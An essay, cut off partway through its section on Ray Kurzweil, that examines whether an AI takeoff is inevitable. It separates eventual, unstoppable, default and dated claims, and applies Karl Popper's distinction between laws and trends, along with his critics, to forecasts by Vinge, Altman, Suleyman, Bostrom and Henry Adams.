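# Is an AI takeoff inevitable? Arguments from laws and trends in the history of technology

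## What it means to say that an AI takeoff is inevitable

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as a human to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The term usually implies that this happens quickly, within months or a few years. Most accounts describe it happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, and the new AI does the next round of research faster or better. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Another, the singularity, is the moment when, according to those who expect it, machines smarter than humans make the future impossible to predict from the past.

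As of December 2026, the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there, though people still direct and review much of it. No publicly known system outclasses the best humans at nearly everything, so no completed takeoff is publicly known. Whether one has begun depends on the definition. OpenAI's chief executive is among those who would say it has, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

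A year earlier, Altman had distinguished researchers using AI to speed up their own work from an AI that updates its own code with no people involved. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), he called the former "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own next generation autonomously.

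### Four claims under one word

People who call all this inevitable can mean at least four things:

- the *eventual* claim: superintelligence is possible, so somebody will build it sooner or later;
- the *unstoppable* claim: it will come whatever people choose to do;
- the *default* claim: it will come unless people deliberately stop it;
- the *dated* claim: it will come by some given year.

The unstoppable claim implies the default claim, but the default claim does not imply the unstoppable one. People who campaign for a ban on superintelligence typically accept only the default claim, since they think a takeoff will happen unless someone prevents it and that a ban could prevent it. A dated claim can be combined with either. "By 2035 if nobody intervenes" is a conditional prediction, while "by 2035 no matter what" is closer to what the philosopher Karl Popper, the best-known critic of supposed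 laws of history, called prophecy.

*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) suggests a notation for dated claims. Plain "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Borretti therefore adds a time limit in years, so someone might hold that "AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI is 10-inevitable", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. The notation makes the claim checkable, but it does not specify whether governments are assumed to try to prevent the outcome or leave it alone.

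Borretti thinks the unstoppable claim is false in any case, because only a few organizations can push the frontier forward, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have little political power to resist regulation. Borretti counts two such companies, both in one city. That leaves out Google, but the argument would be nearly as strong with three or five companies. It is a decent argument against the unstoppable claim, but it doesn't weaken the default claim, because a few companies could still bring about a takeoff on schedule if nobody stops them.

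Problems arise when people use evidence for one claim to support a different one. In Borretti's example, someone argues that we should build superintelligent AI today because humanity will probably no longer be the leading intelligence in a million years. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, just as wanting to die this afternoon doesn't follow from being mortal.

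Amodei comes close to arguing that AI can't be slowed because its invention was inevitable, though nobody makes that argument outright. He writes that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", and soon afterwards that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". Even if the remark about the transistor is right, it implies only that AI would be created at some point after the 1940s. That is equally compatible with superintelligence in 2028 and in 2078, so it doesn't show whether a ten-year slowdown is feasible. Amodei's other argument in the same passage, that rival companies and authoritarian states would carry on if one party stopped, could support the conclusion that AI can't be slowed, but it concerns incentives and enforcement in the present decade. He also proposes slowing autocracies by a few years by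 denying them chips, so that democracies can use the time to proceed more carefully, which implies that the timing is partly open to choice.

### Who has claimed what

The modern form of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote in the magazine Omni in January 1983 (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*). He attached no condition and gave no date beyond "soon". But a few lines later, he remarked that a novelist who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, thereby conceding that at least one thing could interfere.

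Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) was more explicit and more careful. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", but granted that "maybe it won't happen at all". A minority at a 1992 workshop had conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If so, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and Vinge expected computer progress to flatten in the early 2000s and no singularity to follow.

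Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and that progress would continue even if every government on earth understood the threat and feared it. He gets from possible to inevitable by assuming that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. His conclusion is only as strong as that premise. By the mid-1990s he sometimes made a much weaker claim. A profile at Elon University quotes him calling his vision "very narrow" and saying that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to suppose that smarter ones will follow soon after. This version gives no date and does not claim that people will ever make machines as smart as humans.

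Sam Altman is blunter in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), writing that "this technological revolution is unstoppable." The essay is mostly about taxing companies and land to share out the proceeds. Its title refers to Moore's law, here the observation that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled roughly every two years for several decades. Altman expected "a recursive loop of innovation" in which smart machines help make smarter ones. He predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work and perhaps be companions within ten, and do almost everything in the decades after that. The five-year forecast has come true, which supports Altman's sense of where the technology was heading but is not evidence that it was unstoppable, because no government seriously tried to stop it in those five years.

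Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that nearly every foundational technology since fire and stone tools has followed "a single, seemingly immutable law": it gets cheaper and easier to use, and eventually spreads widely. From this he concludes that the present wave of AI and synthetic biology appears impossible to contain, meaning to control, limit and if necessary close down at any stage. This law, however, concerns the spread of technologies that already exist. Cheaper plows and phones are evidence that AI models, once built, will be hard to keep in a few hands, but they are poor evidence that superintelligence, which nobody has built, is coming.

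Suleyman also qualifies the claim more than the wave metaphor suggests. He writes that decisions technologists and societies make at the source "can still shape outcomes". Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes* includes a forecast from the book that AI would probably match people at a great many kinds of task "within the next three years". That period ended in 2026, and he was about right for much work in software and mathematics.

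The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers the most careful version of the eventual claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he conjectures that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He notes that this could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or if people never develop a technology that they could have developed. Obtaining a capability also does not imply using it. Bostrom says that his view of technology is consistent with "denying any strong version of inevitability".

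He has a good argument, though, that distant events can be easier to foresee than near ones. We may not know where a traveler will be an hour into her journey, yet know that she will have arrived after five. In the same way, the claim that a takeoff will happen eventually can be more certain than any claim that it will happen by a given date. This is why people are tempted to treat the dated claims as if they were equally certain.

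### Believers and skeptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into transformationalists, who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists treat the change as certain. They include Vinge, Altman, Suleyman and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who derives the singularity from a law of accelerating returns, according to Fisher and Severini. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, treat the change as probable.

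Weak skeptics accept that long-run forecasts of technology are possible but object to the particular curve. Fisher and Severini cite the physicist Theodore Modis, who believes that all growth levels off. Strong skeptics think that long-run forecasts mean little or deserve low priority. Fisher and Severini's examples are the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to look more than ten years ahead when he estimated the effects of AI.

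The scheme is useful, but it classifies individual claims better than the people who make them. Vinge wrote both "it will" and "maybe it won't happen at all" in one paper, and Suleyman calls his law only "seemingly" immutable. Fisher and Severini also suspect that the weaker position is less independent than it looks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom based his expectation of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century on surveys of experts. The more recent survey had a response rate of only 31 percent, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who attend such conferences probably take AGI seriously already. This is a fair reason to discount the surveys, but it does not show that the mid-century date is wrong.

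Fisher and Severini identify three questions that underlie the camps' positions and that anyone with a view must answer, explicitly or implicitly. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognize it? How far ahead does it make sense to forecast technology? Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stall? They model the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which are problems that must be solved before progress can continue. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, the result is a singularity. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady, and if bottlenecks outpace innovations, the world stagnates. For the pessimistic case, they cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

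In their view, none of the three questions has an answer that science could prove. That was easier to defend in January 2025, when they relied on Acemoglu's argument that systems which learn from human behavior will not do better than humans. Machines have since proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. Whether such machines "really" think remains a philosophical question, but a takeoff does not depend on the answer. The question about the pace of innovation is at least partly one of measurement.

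The literary scholar James O'Sullivan would say that the sorting misses the point. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he calls the talk of destiny a "manufacture of inevitability" that helps companies profit by presenting their decisions as a force of nature. Some of this talk surely does serve them, and that is a reason to check the argument for inevitability. But the argument could still be right even if the people making it profit from it.

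### Three shapes of growth

A dated claim usually rests on a curve, and three curves recur. Write x for the quantity and t for time.

In exponential growth, dx/dt = rx, a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, so it always takes the same time to double. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises with the quantity. In the simplest case, dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), starts out almost exponentially and then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling K, which gives the S-shape that Modis favors.

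The table starts all three at 1 and has each reach 2 in year 10. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 30 | 8 | – | 7.7 |
| 50 | 32 | – | 25 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 92 |

Nobody with ordinary, noisy data could tell the columns apart for the first ten years. The exponential and logistic columns stay close for thirty years, but by year 100 they differ by a factor of eleven. The infinite entry means that the formula must stop being true at some point before year 20, not that anything real becomes infinite. The formula can't be used to predict what happens instead.

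Hyperbolas come up in discussions of AI because of recursive self-improvement. If doubling the capability of AI also doubled the percentage rate at which it improved, growth would be hyperbolic, as in the middle column. Vinge described something similar when he wrote of machines creating still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Altman says that technological progress is exponential and illustrates this by looking back 15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years. But if equally large leaps fell into those ever shorter intervals, the curve would be a hyperbola. Its infinite point would fall on the day he was writing, just as it would fall in 1921 for an author who looked back in the same way from that year.

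The logistic curve also has a weakness, because its ceiling is very hard to estimate before growth starts to slow. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72 percent, which he offered only as a rough figure. Fisher and Severini put the American rate at about 92 percent and still rising. A logistic curve was the right kind to use, since a share of the population cannot pass 100 percent, but his estimate was still twenty points too low. Nobody knows where the ceiling on AI capability is, or whether it is near. A forecaster who extends one of these curves therefore needs a reason from outside the data to think that whatever has driven the growth so far will continue to drive it.

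## Popper's case against laws of history, and its critics

Karl Popper demanded a reason from anyone who claimed to foresee the course of history. Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher of science, best known for holding that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. He traced his thesis that belief in historical destiny is superstition to the winter of 1919–20, and he read a paper on it in Brussels in 1936. After a philosophy journal rejected the manuscript, *The Poverty of Historicism* appeared as three articles in 1944 and 1945, then as a book in Italian, French and English (1957), and later in Brazil as *A Miséria do Historicismo* (Popper, 1980).

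Popper regarded this work as his "war effort", according to the chapter *Popper on Historicism and Marxism* (2018). He dedicated the book to victims of "the fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". The sociologist Eric Dunning quotes the dedication in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology* and suspects that Popper let political passion override his logic. Two of Popper's arguments bear on forecasts of technology. The first, which is central to the body of the book, relies on the difference between laws and trends. Popper thought it showed that historicism was a poor method but did not refute it. He added the second, about the growth of knowledge, in the 1957 preface and considered it a real refutation, but the argument about laws and trends has held up better.

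### Laws and trends

Popper used "historicism" to mean an approach to the social sciences that makes historical prediction their main aim and expects to achieve it by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath the course of history. He admitted that he had improved the doctrine before attacking it, adding arguments in its favor that, as far as he knew, no historicist had ever used.

A law, in Popper's sense, is a universal statement that whenever certain conditions hold, a certain result follows. It rules things out, as the conservation of energy rules out a perpetual-motion machine, but doesn't assert that anything exists. To describe a trend is to state that something changed in a certain direction at a certain time and place. Popper's standard example was population growth, which can go on for centuries or millennia and then change within a few decades. He thought people who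 confused laws with trends had been misled partly by watching trends, and he named technical progress as one.

Popper's account of explanation is why a trend can't replace a law. He held that to explain an event is to deduce it from universal laws and initial conditions, which are facts about the particular case. Suppose a thread breaks. The laws are that every thread of a given structure has a weight above which it snaps, and that for one particular structure this weight is one pound. The initial conditions are that this thread has that structure and that somebody hung two pounds on it. Without the initial conditions, the laws don't imply that this thread will break. A prediction is the same kind of deduction, made before the event.

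Let C(t) mean that the relevant conditions hold in year t, and G(t) that some quantity grows in that year. A law has the form "for every t, if C(t), then G(t)", while a trend has the form "G(t) was true in every year from 1970 until now". To conclude that the quantity will grow in 2035, a forecaster needs both the law and C(2035), and the trend doesn't establish either.

Popper thought a trend could support predictions if someone had explained it and had reason to think its conditions would persist. He imagined astronomers finding that all the planets were drifting slowly towards the sun. Newton's laws alone would not imply this, but they would if a thin gas filled the space between the planets and dragged on them. The drift would last as long as the gas did, so anyone with independent evidence of the gas, and reason to think it would stay, could use the drift to make predictions just as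 if it were a law. Popper called such cases explained trends and granted that John Stuart Mill, who wanted to reduce historical generalizations to deeper laws, had been partly right about them. Summaries often make Popper stricter than he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, for instance, describes him as ruling out even conditional predictions from trends.

In Popper's view, Mill and his followers overlooked the initial conditions that trends depend on. They believed in a general tendency towards a better and happier state and treated it as if it followed from the laws of psychology alone. Popper called such tendencies absolute trends. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces the English passage in which he describes them as "trends which, like laws, do not depend on initial conditions". His remedy is to keep trying to imagine conditions under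 which a favorite trend would disappear. He replied to Marx that nobody should expect the trend towards the accumulation of means of production to continue in a rapidly shrinking population, and that a population might shrink for non-economic reasons. Popper thought historicists couldn't imagine such changes, so he called the poverty of historicism a poverty of imagination.

This argument is hard to fault, partly because Popper demands so little of forecasters. A forecaster can meet his demand by saying that AI will keep improving at its present rate as long as spending on chips keeps growing, the power supply keeps up and governments permit it. But as Popper noted in passing, the conditions of a trend may themselves be trends, and growth in chip spending is one. The forecaster then has to say what that growth depends on, and so on, until reaching a condition that there are independent grounds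 to trust.

Popper also made a more ambitious but less secure argument in the same chapter. He denied that there could be a law of evolution, biological or social, because life on earth and human society have each happened only once. Scientists test a supposed law on new instances, and here there are none. He wrote that watching one caterpillar with the greatest care will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

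Dunning has two good replies. First, if there is only one instance, nobody can find out whether a law governs it, but Popper concluded that no such law exists, which is a different claim. Second, the process is less unique than Popper suggested, since sociologists study structures such as feudal societies and nation-states, of which there have been many. Popper granted that history sometimes repeats itself, as with tyrannies in ancient Greece and in the twentieth century, but he thought the circumstances too different for anyone to expect the parallel to continue.

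Dunning's reply about recurrence works better for technology than for whole societies. Humanity has one history, but many technologies have long records of cost or performance, so a statistician can fit a forecasting rule to some of the data and test it on the rest. The claim that technologies of a certain kind usually get cheaper at about a certain rate therefore has many instances, while the claim that history is heading for superintelligence has at most one so far, our own history.

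### Conditional prediction and prophecy

Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without stating any conditions. Historicists asked why sociologists should not one day predict revolutions in the same way, and this is the comparison Popper worked hardest to refute.

Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional ones ("Y will take place"). Scientists sometimes make unconditional predictions by combining a conditional one with evidence that its conditions hold. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are, in Popper's words as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system comes close, since vast empty space separates it from everything else and its motions repeat. A modern society, by contrast, trades, fights and invents, and never returns to the same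 state. It also reacts to forecasts about itself, which Popper called the Oedipus effect.

Popper uses the word "prophecy" less consistently. He usually means an unconditional forecast of the course of history, but he also calls the forecast of a typhoon a prophecy, because we can do nothing to prevent the typhoon. He uses "technological prediction" for statements like an engineer's claim that a shelter will withstand the typhoon only if we build it in a certain way.

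*Popper on Historicism and Marxism* points out that these are two different definitions. Nobody can change where Mars will be tomorrow, whether or not an astronomer states the forecast's conditions. The same difference separates the claim that an AI takeoff will happen by a certain date from the claim that nobody can stop it. If nobody tried to change a trend while the data came in, the trend could be good evidence for a dated forecast but no evidence about whether people can change it.

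Popper thought that Marx had treated social change like a typhoon, as something people could prepare for and ease but not alter. It is doubtful that this is fair to Marx. In 1881 the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked him whether Russia had to pass through capitalism or could build communism directly on its village communes. If he had relied on a law fixing the order of historical stages, he could have answered at once. Instead he drafted three letters and sent a short fourth, in which he said that Russia did not have to imitate Western Europe. In one draft he wrote of the commune's future, "Everything depends on the historical environment in which it occurs."

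But in an afterword to *Capital*, Marx quoted a reviewer who credited him with showing that one social order "must inevitably pass over" into the next, and he called this a description of his own method. The chapter attributes such passages to his flirting with Hegel's vocabulary, which seems generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar defense by Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Marx did not confuse trends with laws in the way Popper alleged, and that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development are impossible. Whoever is right about Marx, Popper's distinction can still be used to test individual sentences, and Marx, like Vinge a century later, wrote some that confuse trends with laws and some that do not.

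The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, distinguished prediction from prophecy differently. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he used "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. By this definition, a forecast with many conditions can still be prophecy, because none of them covers the discovery that would overturn it. Deutsch had already applied this idea to the sun in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Astrophysicists can calculate how the sun will change over billions of years if nobody interferes with it. They can treat the solar system as isolated only because nobody living in it is powerful enough yet to interfere, but by then our descendants may have both the knowledge and the motive to do so.

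### The argument from the growth of knowledge

Deutsch's version leans on Popper's other argument, the one from the 1957 preface. It runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, on which to base historical predictions.
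5. So the main aim of historicist methods is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

Popper thought that even someone who regards ideas as mere by-products of material conditions would have to accept the opening premise. He gave a short argument and a long one for the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. The short one is that if knowledge really grows, we can't anticipate today what we will only know tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted it was not a proof.

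Popper's long argument is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He first published it in 1950, in a paper on indeterminism in physics. By 1957 he had become dissatisfied with that version and preferred one in an unpublished postscript to his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the postscript version came out in 1982, in *The Open Universe*. Popper called the proof complex and said he would not be surprised if somebody found a simpler one.

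As a rough illustration, suppose a computer has to announce at noon what it will have worked out by one o'clock. If it finishes the calculation before noon, it already has the result and isn't predicting a later one. If it simulates itself to look ahead, the simulation has to include the computer's work on the simulation, so it can't get ahead of the computer. The answer arrives at one o'clock, too late to count as a forecast. Popper described this as prediction turning into retrodiction.

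None of this rules out a faster machine on the outside predicting what a slower one will find. Popper dealt with this case by treating any group of predictors that influence one another as a single predictor. A society, with all its scientists and computers, therefore cannot scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. Using an AI to make the prediction would not help, because the AI would be part of the society. And if the proof works for calculating machines in general, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

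Popper's conclusion is narrower than his talk of a refutation suggests. He wrote that his argument still allows many kinds of social prediction, and that economists can test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them against historical data. Turchin makes predictions to find out which models are right, and he says that he does not prophesy.

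Because of that limit, the argument leaves much of social science unaffected. The limit exempts forecasts of an AI takeoff much less, because a takeoff consists largely of growing knowledge. If the argument works at all, it should apply most strongly to forecasts of this kind.

### Does the argument work?

In 1978 the philosopher Peter Urbach published a critique titled *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* Popper's claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is the obvious one to examine first.

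Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. Popper means things that people will know in fifty years but do not know now, so of course nobody knows them now. But this doesn't show that there will be any such things, or that nobody can predict what people will come to believe. The article compares Popper to a professor who warns his class that they will miss some questions in a multiple-choice exam, since it's impossible to know the answer to a question whose answer you don't know. His reason is true, but the students may still all score full marks.

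The objection succeeds against the short argument. The longer proof about predictors doesn't rely on a play on words, but it also leaves open how much a society will discover that is new to it. The Mises Wire piece confidently predicts that people in a hundred years will know a great deal that nobody now expects, because this has always been so. That is surely right, but it makes Popper's argument rest on a very plausible generalization about the past, when he had promised "strictly logical reasons". Dunning makes the same complaint about the premise that knowledge strongly influences history, since a crude Marxist would deny it and only evidence could show that the Marxist is wrong.

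This generalization is especially awkward for Popper because it requires a small amount of the historicism he criticizes. "New knowledge has kept changing the course of history, often in ways nobody expected, and will go on doing so" describes a trend and extends it. By Popper's own rules, it holds only while certain conditions last, such as the survival of free inquiry and of people with the means to pursue it.

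Even if we can't predict the growth of knowledge, it also doesn't follow that we can't predict history. The argument shows at most that we can't foresee every important development. As Mises Wire observes, we might still foresee some particular development, and the argument doesn't rule out that the end of capitalism is one of them. A defender of Popper could reply that an unforeseen discovery might upset any forecast, but some forecasts are more vulnerable than others. Almost no invention would stop Japan's population from being older in ten years than it is now, while many could change which companies dominate an industry in thirty years.

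### Predicting a rate without predicting a discovery

People have often foreseen an advance without knowing how to make it. Early in the twentieth century, as Mises Wire notes, some expected television without any idea how to build a set. The Human Genome Project is a better case, because it had a schedule. When it began in 1990, its planners did not know the human DNA sequence, but they expected to have it within fifteen years. They had a definite question, a method they had reason to believe would answer it, and an estimate of how fast the method would improve. They announced the project's completion in 2003, two years early.

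Effects can be foreseeable in the same way. If battery prices halve, more people will buy electric cars, whatever chemistry the battery makers use. Popper's argument rules out forecasts that require knowing what a discovery will be, but not those that require only knowing how quickly discoveries of some kind arrive, or how they affect a price or a test score.

Dunning draws a similar distinction, between the form of knowledge and its content, and argues that Popper considered only content. Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century founder of sociology, had a theory about form, in which thought passes from a theological stage through a metaphysical one to a scientific one. If such a theory were successful, one could predict the kind of knowledge people would have without predicting any particular piece of it. Comte's stages are too vague to be a very encouraging example. Dunning's more useful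 suggestion is that one can extend a trend towards the growth of knowledge into the future if there are grounds for believing that the conditions maintaining it will last. This applies Popper's own account of explained trends to the growth of knowledge, which Popper had tried to show could not be predicted.

So a forecast of AI progress does not fail merely because nobody knows what researchers will discover next year. But the genome planners knew that a sequence existed and that their machines could read it, and nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence. If present methods will get there with more computing power and a steady supply of small improvements, a forecaster may need to know only the rates of progress. If getting there takes a new kind of idea, a smooth record of small improvements is weak evidence about when that idea will come. Much of the disagreement about timing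 is about which of these situations we are in.

### Probabilities instead of prophecies

Even then, a forecaster can give the probability of a breakthrough without knowing what it will be. Suppose breakthroughs of the necessary size occur at random, on average λ times a year. The chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). If they average one every twenty years, the chance is 39 percent within a decade, 63 percent within twenty years and 92 percent within fifty.

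The formula does require an estimate of λ. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely that such ideas arrive once in ten years and once in a hundred should put the chance within a decade at 36 percent, close to the earlier figure. Over fifty years, the chance falls from 92 percent to 69 percent. In this example, doubt about the rate lowers the longer forecast most, which was close to certain when the rate was fixed. The formula also assumes that λ stays constant, which is again a trend that depends on conditions. If funding dries up, or if AI takes over the research, λ changes.

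Popper attacked claims of historical inevitability, and a forecaster who gives an event a 39 percent chance of happening by 2040 is not making one. Popper did think it a mistake to see scientific theories as provisional until they became "highly probable", but that objection concerns the probability that a theory is true, not the probability that an event will happen. The 39 percent figure may still be badly wrong. Its author should expect to be judged, over many such forecasts, by whether things given a 39 percent chance happen about 39 percent of the time.

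Some skeptics draw more from Popper than his argument supports. One black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. A skeptic might treat superintelligence as a black swan that nobody has yet produced, and conclude that until somebody does, we may assume people won't build it this century. But a believer could equally argue that until somebody shows there is an insurmountable obstacle, we may assume people can build it this century. Both choose a burden of proof that suits their side. The swan example shows which observation would refute which statement, but deciding what to believe before that observation is made requires weighing the evidence on both sides.

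It is still useful to ask whether a claim about superintelligence could be refuted. The claim that it will exist by 2035 would be refuted if that date passed without it. No number of centuries without superintelligence would refute the claim that somebody will eventually build it. The claim that superintelligence is unstoppable isn't tested until somebody seriously tries to stop it, so the fact that nobody has refuted the claim before then is not evidence for it.

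### Where the Singularity falls

The article *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* applies Popper's categories to AI. It notes that many writers present the singularity as both the inevitable result of advances in computing and the natural outcome of broader patterns in human knowledge or history. It places such speculation on the border between technological prediction and prophecy, because people regard the singularity both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason.

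The idea of a takeoff involves both kinds of prediction. The claim that engineers could build a machine of a certain ability by taking certain steps is a technological prediction, like the one about the shelter, and engineers can test parts of it by taking some of the steps. The claim that history leads there anyway is like the prediction about the typhoon. What happens afterwards is even harder to predict. Vinge held that people can't predict a world run by minds greater than their own, so his theory, if true, rules out detailed forecasts of its own consequences. The article looks at how the novelists Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling imagined such worlds, and it concludes that the attempt calls for more skepticism about our ability to understand our own history than even Popper allowed.

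### Five questions for a forecast

The dispute over Popper raises five questions to ask about any law, trend or mechanism said to determine a technology's future.

1. Is it a law or a trend? A law has to hold wherever its conditions do. If the statement is really a report of what one quantity did over one period, it is a trend, even if its author calls it a law.
2. Does the forecaster state the conditions? These are whatever keeps the trend going, such as money, materials, skilled people or permission. It should be possible to describe a situation in which the trend would stop, and to say whether there are independent grounds for expecting the conditions to last.
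3. Does the forecast need the content of future knowledge, or only a rate? If it depends on a particular discovery that nobody has made, Popper's argument has real force against it. If it needs only the pace of improvement, the argument has much less, though the pace still has to come from evidence.
4. Has the method passed out-of-sample tests? Fitting a curve to the past is easy, and many curves will fit. A method earns trust when it gets right some data that its author did not use to build it, preferably for many technologies or over a long stretch of time.
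5. Does it treat people's choices as fixed? A forecast may assume that governments, companies and researchers will go on behaving as they have. That's a legitimate condition if the forecaster says so. It becomes a prophecy of the typhoon kind when the forecaster goes on to conclude that they could not behave otherwise.

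## Laws of accelerating progress: Henry Adams and Ray Kurzweil

Henry Adams (1838–1918), an American historian and great-grandson of President John Adams, twice tried to write a formula for the speed of history. For years his favorite measure was the horsepower of ocean steamers, which he expected to stop growing when coal ran short. Then he saw the dynamos at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair and, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, began to think that "infinite costless energy within a generation" was possible.

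Adams set out his first formula, the "law of acceleration", in a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years since 1840. He took this as a measure of general progress, and expected that at this rate Americans alive in 2000 would control unlimited power. In Popper's terms, he had found a sixty-year trend in one quantity. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the power a thousandfold by 2000. World energy use actually rose about tenfold over the twentieth century, and better engines and power stations multiplied the useful power by perhaps another two or three.

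### Adams's square roots

Adams set out a second, much stranger formula in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He wrote it in 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after his death in a collection of Henry's essays, *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). In chemistry, a phase is a state such as ice, water or steam, and a substance passes abruptly from one to the next. Adams supposed that human thought does the same. He first modelled its progress on the path of a comet falling towards the sun, but rejected this as too slow, since by his reckoning society's power had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. He settled on a "law of squares", by which the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before. Each phase would therefore last the square root of the time that the previous one took.

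Adams needed one measured phase to start from, and he chose the Mechanical Phase, which began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes and ended around 1900 with electricity and radium. Squaring its 300 years gave 90,000 years for the Religious Phase before it, and taking square roots gave the lengths of the phases after it. He also considered that the Mechanical Phase might last another century, and the table shows both cases.

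| Phase | Years, if the Mechanical Phase ends in 1900 | End | Years, if it ends in 2000 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 | 160,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 | 400 | 2000 |
| Electric | 17.3 | 1917 | 20 | 2020 |
| Ethereal | 4.2 | 1921 | 4.5 | about 2025 |

Adams gave both of the dates that later writers attribute to him. He predicted that thought would come to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921, or around 2025 at the latest.

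Adams's dates depend on taking the square root of a time measured in years, and nothing in history makes the year the right unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the Electric Phase would have ended in 1905, four years before Adams wrote. In centuries, the square root of 3 is about 1.7, so the phase would last until 2073. The formula also doesn't lead to a limit. If one keeps taking square roots, the phases shrink towards one year each and go on forever. Adams has thought reaching its limit in 1921 only because his list of phases ends there.

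Adams's description of the Ethereal Phase also fared badly. He named it after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists believed carried light. Einstein had made the ether unnecessary in 1905, and physicists were abandoning it at about the time Adams expected everyone to start thinking in terms of it. His forecast of what would follow the phase covered most possible outcomes, since it allowed either a long stationary period or a control of cosmic forces as startling as the change of water into vapor.

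It isn't clear how much of this Adams believed. He said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and that if the arrangement failed to fit the facts, a physicist should assign new values and try again. Brooks wrote that Henry loved paradox but was intensely serious about his philosophy. Either way, the essay shows that someone can derive a precise date from history with only one period, whose start and end are debatable, and a rule borrowed from another science.

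### Kurzweil's law

Ray Kurzweil had far better data than Adams. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution speeds up because each stage provides better methods for producing the next, and he counted technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and as computers get cheaper and more useful, people invest more in improving them. He concluded that progress grows exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth itself grows.

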